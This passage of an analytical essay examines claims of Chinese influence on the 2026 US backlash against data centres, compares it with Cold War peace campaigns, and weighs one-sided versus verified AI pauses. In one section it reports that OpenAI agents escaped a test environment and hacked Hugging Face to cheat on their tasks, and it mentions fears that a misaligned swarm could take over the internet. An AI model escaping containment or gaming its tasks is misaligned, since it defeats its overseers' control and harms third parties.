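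Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, doubts that a Chinese government serious about secretly shaping the debate would have used OpenAI's own product. Masley reports this in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and adds that nobody has solid evidence that the central government directed the operation. A contractor with a quota of posts to fill seems at least as likely to be responsible.

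### The accounts on X

On 27 August X said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported the finding along with a survey in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. Nearly all of that increase must have come from people who rarely, if ever, saw posts from the 200 accounts.

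X did not publish figures on how many people had responded to the posts. DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience. She also gives an earlier example of large networks achieving little. Six networks that Twitter had linked to China and Iran posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the 2022 American elections, and about 84 percent of the tweets got no likes.

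The August announcement may not have been a new discovery. TechSpot noticed that at least two of the images X gave as examples had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, and DiResta thinks the two companies had probably found parts of the same network. Treating the reports as independent confirmations may therefore mean counting the same operators twice. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

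### Rare earths in Texas and Oklahoma

Chinese operators had tried something similar in 2022. The Australian company Lynas was planning a plant in Texas to process rare earths, a group of metals whose market China dominates. Fake accounts posing as Texans warned that rare-earth plants in Texas and Oklahoma would cause radioactive contamination, cancer and birth defects. The network also attacked the Canadian company Appia and the American company USA Rare Earth after announcements of new production in North America. Masley reports that the security firm Mandiant concluded the posts had attracted limited engagement.

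The 2022 campaign is a useful precedent for judging intent. Its operators impersonated Americans and used environmental fears, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant both judged that the purpose was to hinder a competitor. OpenAI adds that in both cases Chinese leaders had recently named the industry as a priority in their five-year planning. That parallel is weaker, since such plans name many industries. The 2022 campaign also gives no reason to expect much effect, because it seems to have persuaded about as few people as the 2026 campaign.

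### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

The most influential accusation came three weeks before OpenAI's report, from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. The institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) describes three channels of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of nonprofits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and rich European donors. Its author, Sam Lyman, had worked for the Treasury secretary and for Riot Platforms, a company with interests in digital assets and AI infrastructure.

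The evidence on state media is solid because anyone can read or watch the coverage. In October 2025 the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising American electricity prices, while the Chinese government was paying up to half of the energy costs of its own data centres. The Soviet Union applied a similar double standard when it praised marches in Bonn and arrested independent peace activists at home.

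However, much of this coverage repeated what American journalists had already published. Alethea, a company that studies online threats, found about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of their output on AI. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) traced many of Alethea's public examples to PBS, Reuters, the *New York Times* and other Western sources. Alethea did find two invented stories from a Russia-linked network, but these were about data centres in Armenia. It warned that such activity could stall permits, yet told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

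Singham is an American who lives in Shanghai. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that groups he funded coordinated their work and took positions close to Beijing's. He told the newspaper that he did not follow instructions from any party or government. The network moved about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. CodePink, an anti-war organisation with ties to Singham and co-founded by his wife, has campaigned against data centres.

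The claim that the Chinese government supplied the money is much less secure. The Bitcoin Policy Institute relies on a charge sheet from a case about an Indian news site, in which Indian police called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". A charge sheet contains police accusations. The report cites no judgment, but its conclusion describes the payments as "judicially identified". Several groups named in the report told the *Washington Post* that they had no Chinese funding.

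The timing is also evidence against the idea that Singham's groups started the protests. Masley, who disagrees with the campaign against data centres, found that nearly all of the groups' material on the subject dates from mid-2025 or later. By then, local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects.

The institute made a better case in a second report, published on 29 June. It examined 21 local campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party whose leaders overlap with those of Singham's nonprofits. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party led the opposition, trained residents to canvass and ran a petition that collected 20,000 signatures. The county executive then paused data centre permits. Communists with paid staff gave West German campaigners the same kind of practical help, and in Maryland the party's help plausibly affected a decision.

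Even in Maryland, the evidence has two gaps. The second report does not show that Singham funds the party, which dates from 2004, and it is unclear whether residents would have won the pause with other organisers. Elsewhere the party often did less. In DeForest, Wisconsin, for example, an ordinary residents' group led the campaign, and the party "provided support". The institute itself wrote that American opposition was "real and mostly homegrown".

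The argument about the third channel, charitable funding, is the weakest, though it cites the largest sum. The institute said that foreign-linked charities had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy, and that a significant part now went to groups fighting data centres. According to Masley, the total consists mostly of grants made over ten years to hundreds of organisations working on climate, health and other causes. The donors were mainly Swiss, British and Danish. Some recipients later opposed data centres, but nobody has shown how much of the money paid for that opposition.

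The institute linked one donor, the Oak Foundation in Geneva, to China by citing its grants to reduce pollution from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of construction projects abroad. Masley found that one such grant, in 2018, was for $1 million. A foundation that pays people to persuade China to build fewer coal plants is trying to influence Chinese policy, so the grants are weak evidence that China influences the foundation.

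Finally, the institute pointed to a December 2025 letter in which more than 230 organisations asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill 107 days later, and the institute thought this speed was typical of coordinated advocacy. The advocacy probably was coordinated, in the ordinary sense that groups signing a joint letter talk to one another. Masley searched the signatories for connections to Singham's network and found loose ones for two. The institute left open whether the three channels it described worked together, which it called a matter for investigators.

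### The accusations in Utah

The most specific accusation, which was discredited within weeks, came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality. He was the lead investor in Stratos, a planned data centre in Utah that drew hundreds of protesters. He said on Fox News that his team had found "two cells" in the state working for the Chinese government. He named the Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive group, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that advises Democratic candidates.

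Both denied it. Michigan Public reports that NPR checked the alliance's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years. According to the alliance, O'Leary had alleged millions in Chinese money, which is hard to reconcile with that revenue. On 25 June he said he had "no evidence" that China funded either organisation or the people he had named, most of whom sued him for defamation.

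Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, claimed more broadly that "foreign-directed propaganda" was bombarding any place that tried to build data centres. Fortune (2026) noted that neither he nor O'Leary offered concrete evidence. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups also blamed what they believed were bots driven by China and its proxies, and that critics accused the groups of using China as a bogeyman.

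Linvill told NPR that his team had looked for a coordinated Chinese campaign but that they "haven't found much". He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had little need for them. In a Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans already opposed building data centres in their communities.

### The letters to the Justice Department

Members of Congress used these reports to request an investigation. Senator Tom Cotton alone signed a letter dated 10 June to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). He wrote that "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party" was trying to manipulate American policy and opinion on data centres. He cited two sources, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and the 2023 *New York Times* article. He did not mention OpenAI's report, which came out the same day.

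Cotton's letter claimed more than its sources supported. The institute had not shown that the Communist Party led the European donors, but in the paragraph after the one about Singham, Cotton described their $2 billion as money from charities "tied to this campaign". He also overstated the Indian police accusation, writing that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the network's ultimate paymaster.

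Representative Lance Gooden and five other House members wrote to Blanche on 21 July (Representative Gooden's office, 2026). Their evidence was better, since they cited OpenAI as well as both of the institute's reports. They were also more careful, saying that the reports raised questions about how far foreign-linked groups might be shaping the debate. They asked the department to check whether organisations lobbying on AI infrastructure or chip exports should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. They also cited a Fox News report of a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. An investigation is not a charge, and Cotton had complained in June that prosecutors had charged nobody in the network under the act.

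The act requires people who do political work at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, or of certain other foreign interests, to register with the Justice Department. Merely agreeing with a foreign government does not trigger this requirement. For example, a resident who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill does not become a foreign agent if CGTN takes the same view.

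The pressure increased in September. Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, had alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting tax-exempt groups and had urged the tax authorities to look into China-linked money. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, describes a Justice Department warning that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. If officials apply the warning broadly, campaigners could face legal risk because a foreign broadcaster repeats their arguments.

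### Senator Sanders's panel

The accusation most closely related to a pause concerns a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Sanders hosted at the US Capitol on 29 April. Two of the four speakers were Chinese. Zeng Yi is dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Xue Lan is a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs a government expert committee on AI and is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the US and China "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for "safe zones" of cooperation.

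These facts are documented, but the Bitcoin Policy Institute inferred much more, describing the panel as "the culmination of an influence campaign". It pointed out that both men had often appeared in Chinese state media and that Xue shared Beijing's objections to American limits on chip exports. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that allies of the American technology industry also criticised Sanders for the event.

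The institute did not explain how Sanders chose the speakers, though an influence campaign would have had to affect that choice. An ordinary explanation is that the panel was partly about an international AI treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements, and a discussion of a treaty with China is more useful with Chinese participants. Both men were obvious choices, as Masley argues. Zeng had addressed the UN Security Council on AI, and Xue had written about extreme AI risks in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known researchers.

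The timing does not fit the accusation very well either. Sanders called for a data-centre moratorium in December and introduced his bill on 25 March, a month before the panel. The bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, which would include China, and a campaign run from Beijing is unlikely to have asked for that.

Audiences should know about Xue's government post when he argues against export controls. But he appeared openly under his own name, as the Soviet speakers did at the American freeze meeting in March 1981, so his listeners could take his position into account. This is very different from posing on X as an American who cannot afford the electricity bill.

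### Paid messages about the Chinese threat

American companies and investors were also paying to influence the debate. In May *Wired* reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit, had paid influencers to promote AI and present China as a technological threat. The group has ties to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. It had about $50 million in cash by the end of August, when it announced a campaign in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

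Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended selling advanced chips to China. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, but it explains how it traced the links.

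Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified more than 400 fake accounts, most of them posing as Americans, and traced them to an Israeli influence operation. It says that since November 2025 the accounts have supported the chipmaker Nvidia's side in the argument over exports to China and dismissed calls to slow the industry down. Nobody has shown who paid for the accounts, and Nvidia said it had recently learned of them and had not been able to identify their source.

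### Why amplification is weak evidence of control

On 10 June *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, retold the *Wired* story about Build American AI in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026). The story embarrassed people who were warning Americans about China, so the newspaper had a good reason to spread it, and its decision to do so is not evidence that Beijing controls *Wired*.

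An example with invented numbers shows how little an observer can learn from such amplification. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival controls a protest movement. There is a 95 percent chance that the rival would promote a movement it controlled, and an 80 percent chance that it would promote an independent movement that suited it, because repeating someone else's complaint takes almost no effort.

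In a hypothetical set of 2,000 such movements, the rival controls 100 and promotes 95 of those. It also promotes 1,520 of the 1,900 independent ones. It therefore controls 95 of the 1,615 movements it promotes, or about 6 percent. Seeing the rival promote a movement should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the rival controls it from 5 percent to about 6. With the same promotion rates, an observer who started at 50 percent should move only to about 54.

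A secret payment would be much stronger evidence of control. Suppose 100 of 2,000 movements are controlled, and investigators would find a secret payment in 40 percent of the controlled movements and 1 percent of the independent ones. They would then find payments in 40 controlled movements and 19 independent ones, so finding a payment would raise the probability that a movement is controlled from 5 percent to about 68 percent. The 1 percent figure may be too low, though, because Moscow kept paying Italy's communists while they defied it.

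Most of the public evidence about China and data centres in 2026 is of the first kind. State media and fake accounts repeated complaints that were already popular, as they would probably have done whether or not China had any control over the protesters. However, the calculation is only about control. A rival can help a movement without controlling it, so it also matters how much the help achieved.

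### Data centres, chips or a pause?

Hardly any of this activity was about an AI pause. The posts OpenAI described were about electricity bills, tariffs, rare earths and the company's own security. None of its examples included a warning that AI might escape human control or a call to stop developing it. Singham's groups criticised data centres and American export controls. Ending the controls would make it easier for China to build powerful AI, so opposing them is different from trying to slow the technology down.

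In an October article, *Activist network wants you scared of AI*, Crozier (2026) accuses a network of groups of frightening Americans about AI "unless China's using it". Crozier presents AI as a recent addition to the groups' older complaints about American capitalism and the military. The only covert foreign network known to have taken a position on slowing AI, the one Model Republic traced to Israel, opposed it.

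A realist could answer that the label matters less than the effect. Developers need data centres to train more capable systems, so a US moratorium on building them would partly act as a one-sided pause, whatever its supporters wanted. Two Democratic senators objected to Sanders's bill on these grounds, with John Fetterman calling it "China First". The bill's export ban partly answers them because it would make advanced chips harder for China to get, but it would not stop China from building data centres with chips it makes itself.

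Complaints about data centres are also much safer for Beijing to spread than a warning about AI itself would be. Higher electricity bills in Ohio do not harm China, just as radioactive waste in Texas would not have harmed it in 2022. But if Chinese accounts repeated the warning that advanced AI endangers people in both countries, they would invite questions about China's own laboratories. That may be why investigators have not reported any such posts. The operators may also have chosen the more popular grievance, or investigators looking for posts about data centres may have missed others about a pause.

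## What the Cold War case implies for AI pause advocacy

Most people who publicly asked for slower AI development in 2026 wanted China to slow down too. The realist warning therefore applies less to them than to the West Germans who signed the Krefeld Appeal, which asked only their own government for restraint. The warning applies fully to a pause by the United States alone.

### What campaigners and companies ask for

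In a one-sided AI pause, one country stops alone. In a conditional pause, a country stops only if its rival does too. In a treaty pause, countries stop under a verified agreement.

PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, asks governments to agree to a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would have to approve large training runs.

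Employees of the AI companies have asked for less. *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (Euronews, 2026) reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition for a slowdown in late July 2026, after a hacking incident in which AI models broke loose. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). This is a cautious request, because nobody has to stop work until the tools exist.

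The proposal that drew the most attention came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and could outrun its developers' ability to control it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
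2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

The company heads were not endorsing PauseAI's demand. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He seemed a little more open in December, when EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reported that he would consider a temporary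 halt if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement could last. Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slowdown, therefore already accepts much of the realist argument.

### How Washington and Beijing answered

President Trump played down the calls the next day, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His opposition matters even for a voluntary slowdown. Leicht and Singer note that companies would need the government to remove legal barriers before they could coordinate, and that some people think Trump could use antitrust law to stop them.

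Beijing was more hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

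Moscow's press, by contrast, had praised the American freeze campaign. If Beijing had wanted to exploit an American slowdown in the same way, September 2026 was an obvious opportunity, but it attacked the idea's main advocate instead. This is only moderate evidence about its intentions, because Amodei's essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Beijing was rejecting both requests together, and might respond differently to a call for American restraint alone.

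Less than two weeks later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither passage mentions slowing down. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) says Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. China afterwards called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

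### Who is ahead

Reagan objected that a nuclear freeze in 1982 would have favoured Moscow in Europe, where its new missiles were already in place. In 2026 the United States leads China in AI, at least in the most capable models. A pause that stopped both countries at once would preserve that lead, so China could now make the same objection.

A realist can accept all this and still worry that the United States would lose its lead if American campaigners won a pause at home and China kept working. Bauschard (2026), who is otherwise sceptical about talk of a race, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

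The advocate's best reply is that now is a good time to offer China a deal, because equal restraint would leave the United States ahead. Bauschard also asks which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is and how long it will last. A country's best model could be a few months behind its rival's while the country is still stronger in manufacturing or energy. The size of the American lead is also uncertain. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

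### Whether the danger falls on the builder

An SS-20 was dangerous mainly to the people it was aimed at. The Soviets had to fear retaliation and perhaps nuclear winter, but they did not expect the missile itself to harm them. By contrast, Amodei worries most about an AI system escaping control, which would endanger its developer as well as everyone else.

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. The economic damage was small. Amodei thinks that a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned with its developers' wishes could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

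This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it favours the advocates. If the danger is real, China would be taking a serious risk by racing ahead while the United States paused, so it has its own reason to be careful. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has already called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

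But leaders act on the dangers they believe in, so a government that thinks loss of control is unlikely will see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. Other dangers, such as cyberattacks, fall mainly on whoever the builder chooses to attack, as missiles did. Official Chinese statements about safety are weak evidence of what Beijing would give up. Xi gave a speech in July 2026 on building a "just and equitable" system of AI governance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, but a government can give such a speech without slowing its laboratories.

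The shared danger also weakens the case for one country pausing alone. If an uncontrolled AI system in Shanghai would harm people in Chicago, an American pause does not protect them from it unless the pause also slows AI development in China.

### Whether anyone can check

The INF Treaty covered missiles and launchers that inspectors could count. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but it is much harder to tell from the outside whether its computers are training a new system or answering customers' questions. Software is also easy to copy, and a pause on training would have to define "training".

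Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. For now this is the realist's strongest argument, because if nobody can check a mutual pause, a country that keeps its word may be pausing alone without knowing it.

Advocates can reply that this is a reason to develop the checks, which is roughly what the company employees asked for. Amodei's embedded evaluators could test the method inside American companies first. It is much less clear that Beijing would let foreign evaluators into Chinese laboratories, or that Washington would let Chinese evaluators into Anthropic. Moscow eventually accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty, but that was under Gorbachev.

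### Who can press the Chinese government

The realist's point about open and closed societies applies here too. josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. American politicians have to consider those opinions because voters can remove them from office. If most Chinese people felt the same way, they could not vote Xi out over it, and an independent protest group would risk the kind of treatment that Moscow's Trust Group received.

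Scientists have better access to leaders than protesters do. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who spoke at Senator Sanders's panel, advises China's cabinet. Western scientists reached Gorbachev in a similar way, through institutes and meetings that the Soviet state approved. This route worked slowly and needed a leader willing to listen, but it did not require free elections in Moscow.

It can be hard to tell whether such a scholar is advising the government or speaking for it. In *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), written for the state broadcaster CGTN, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua describes attending closed-door policy discussions in Geneva. Stan reports that in September the state-run newspaper *Global Times* quoted Xiao among the researchers criticising Amodei's plan. Xiao made a fair point, that Anthropic competes with Chinese models, but a Western reader cannot tell whether Xiao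 would have been free to praise the plan.

### A movement or the companies

Housewives, pastors and students did much of the work in the Western peace campaigns. In September 2026, the most prominent calls for restraint on AI came from AI company leaders. Realists have little basis for suspecting foreign influence behind these calls, since Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants to deny China the chips it needs.

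It is more natural to suspect a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Equal restraint benefits whoever is ahead, whether a company or a country. A slower race would give Anthropic's competitors less chance to overtake it, and costly safety rules may be harder on small companies.

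There is also evidence on the other side. AI shares fell after the essay, and Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Martin thinks market reactions give the companies a strong incentive to keep going. A scheme to protect Anthropic's lead also doesn't explain why the heads of companies trailing Anthropic endorsed the slowdown. Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to slow down unless it can be sure the other won't take advantage.

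The companies' support helps groups such as PauseAI by making the warning more credible, since the people giving it know the systems and have money to lose. But it also lets opponents dismiss the whole cause as marketing, and lets companies present a modest slowdown as the responsible alternative to stopping.

### Three pauses in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the type of pause. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, both countries progress at the same speed, and the leader then stops for a year.

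| Pause | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Leader's position afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided | 0 months | 12 months | 4 months behind |
| Conditional, and the rival keeps it | 0 months | 0 months | 8 months ahead |
| Conditional, but the rival cheats for 3 months before detection | 0 months | 3 months | 5 months ahead |

In each case, the leader loses one month of its lead for every month the rival works while the leader is idle. Detection can therefore take some time, as long as it comes well before the eight months run out. The third row assumes that the rival stops when caught or that the leader resumes work.

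The one-sided pause also gives the world less extra time than its length suggests. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a level that the leader has not yet reached but would reach first without a pause. If the leader stops for a year, the rival reaches that level only eight months later than the leader would have. The leader therefore loses its position in the last four months of the pause without making anyone safer. A mutual pause delays the danger by the full twelve months if both sides keep it.

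A slowdown shrinks the leader's lead in the same way as a halt, but by less. If the leader works at half speed for a year while the rival carries on as before, the leader makes six months of progress and the rival makes twelve, so an eight-month lead shrinks to two. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But if the US and China normally progress at the same speed, such a slowdown among democratic countries alone would sacrifice most of it, unless something slowed China as well. This helps explain why he wants to keep the chip controls.

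The two countries are unlikely to progress at the same speed. American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers were extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, but China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. If the rival does learn partly by copying, it will slow down when the leader stops releasing anything new, and the estimate of four months behind is too pessimistic. The estimate could also be too optimistic. If AI systems speed up AI research, the country that takes the lead might pull away quickly, and four months could matter a great deal.

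### What a rival gains from the wording

Compared with no pause, the rival's position improves by twelve months in the first row, not at all in the second and by three months in the third. The rival could therefore gain a large advantage by promoting the demand "America must stop", while giving up almost nothing. It gains nothing by promoting "both must stop, with inspections" unless it can cheat, and it has to give up a year of its own progress. A rival that is behind may dislike a joint pause even if everyone complies, because it stays behind.

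The Krefeld Appeal and the American freeze resolution differed in what they required each country to stop doing. Readers can test a demand about AI by asking what each country would have to stop on the day it was met.

They should apply it to Amodei's plan too. He wants China to join a slowdown eventually while the United States continues to deny it chips, so the plan requires more of China than of the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that this raises an obvious question for Beijing about what "exactly" such cooperation would look like. The Stockholm Appeal of 1950 similarly asked more of the United States than of the Soviet Union, since it called on both to ban a weapon in which the United States was far ahead. Amodei can defend the chip controls as protection in case talks fail, but they still make it harder to persuade a Chinese official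 that Amodei is describing a shared danger rather than an American plan to win.

For the same reason, Americans should not treat every Chinese endorsement alike. Reactive devaluation is a reasonable response if Beijing endorses a pause by the United States alone. But if Beijing endorsed a verified pause that also stopped its own laboratories, that would be the best available evidence that it took the danger seriously, because it would be offering to give something up.

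### Lessons for campaigners

The clearest lesson is that the text people sign should ask both countries for restraint. This may lose a campaign some support, as the Belgian polls on the missiles suggest, but the American freeze movement shows that a two-sided demand can be very popular.

American campaigners can pressure only Washington, which seems to push them towards a one-sided demand. They can avoid this by asking Washington to propose a verified pause to China and pay for the inspection methods. An American government can do both by itself without stopping any AI work.

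Campaigns should also publish who funds them, and how much each funder gives, before anyone asks. In the pipeline experiment, news of foreign help turned people against the protesters, and in Denmark the exposure of KGB contacts hurt peace groups. The published list should include money from AI companies and their investors, because a group that calls for safety rules while secretly taking a company's money risks the same reaction.

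Coalitions need to stay free to criticise the rival state. The West German consensus rule let any participating group keep criticism of the SS-20 out of a joint text. A coalition for an AI pause could decide its text by majority vote, or agree in advance that any speaker may criticise Chinese laboratories and censorship from its platform. Groups that want a short list of demands can accept the second arrangement more easily. If a partner leaves over it, the coalition learns that the partner was unwilling to tolerate such criticism.

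Independent people in the rival country deserve support, but they should decide how much publicity they get. Western publicity seems to have helped Olga Medvedkova in Moscow. In East Berlin it helped Barbara Einhorn, a foreigner, but did not keep the women she had visited out of prison. A Chinese researcher who privately wants a slowdown may be safer if campaigners quietly invite them to a technical workshop than if they protest outside the embassy. Campaigners can also talk to official Chinese experts if they say who the experts work for and don't give up other contacts to keep the meetings going.

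A campaign accused of serving China can answer better with records than with indignation. Tax documents did much to undercut Kevin O'Leary's accusation against the Alliance for a Better Utah. Campaigners should keep accounts, minutes showing who proposed each demand, and a list of meetings with foreign officials. Minutes would be especially useful, because historians still cannot tell who first proposed the West German consensus rule.

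### Lessons for officials

Officials should judge the demand separately from the people who support it. A treaty with good inspections would bind China even if China had secretly paid for the campaign for it. The United States could lose its lead by pausing, even if the campaign for an American pause had no foreign involvement. Likewise, whether the nuclear winter theory was correct did not depend on who helped to spread it.

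Governments that find interference should publish precise findings. Denmark's detailed case against a Soviet diplomat had more effect than Reagan's charge against unnamed agents. OpenAI's June 2026 report is a good model in one respect, because it described what the Chinese operators posted and noted that hardly anyone responded. An official statement should specify whether the evidence concerns the rival's intentions, its actions, the campaign or government policy. It should also give the size of the audience and state what investigators looked for and did not find.

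Precise accusations also protect people who merely agree with a foreign government. A vague warning that critics of AI may be helping China could frighten off a church group that has never dealt with a Chinese official, while leaving a real covert campaign undisturbed. Officials who have evidence of a secret payment can name the payer and the recipient and let the recipient respond.

Governments that reject a one-sided pause can learn from NATO's 1979 offer of talks, which strengthened the case for the missiles among people who wanted to try negotiation first. A serious US proposal for a verified slowdown could have a similar effect. If Beijing accepted, both countries would gain time. If it refused, Americans who want a pause would see more clearly which government was blocking it. The dialogue agreed in September gives the White House a place to make such a proposal, although Trump has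 so far shown no interest in one.
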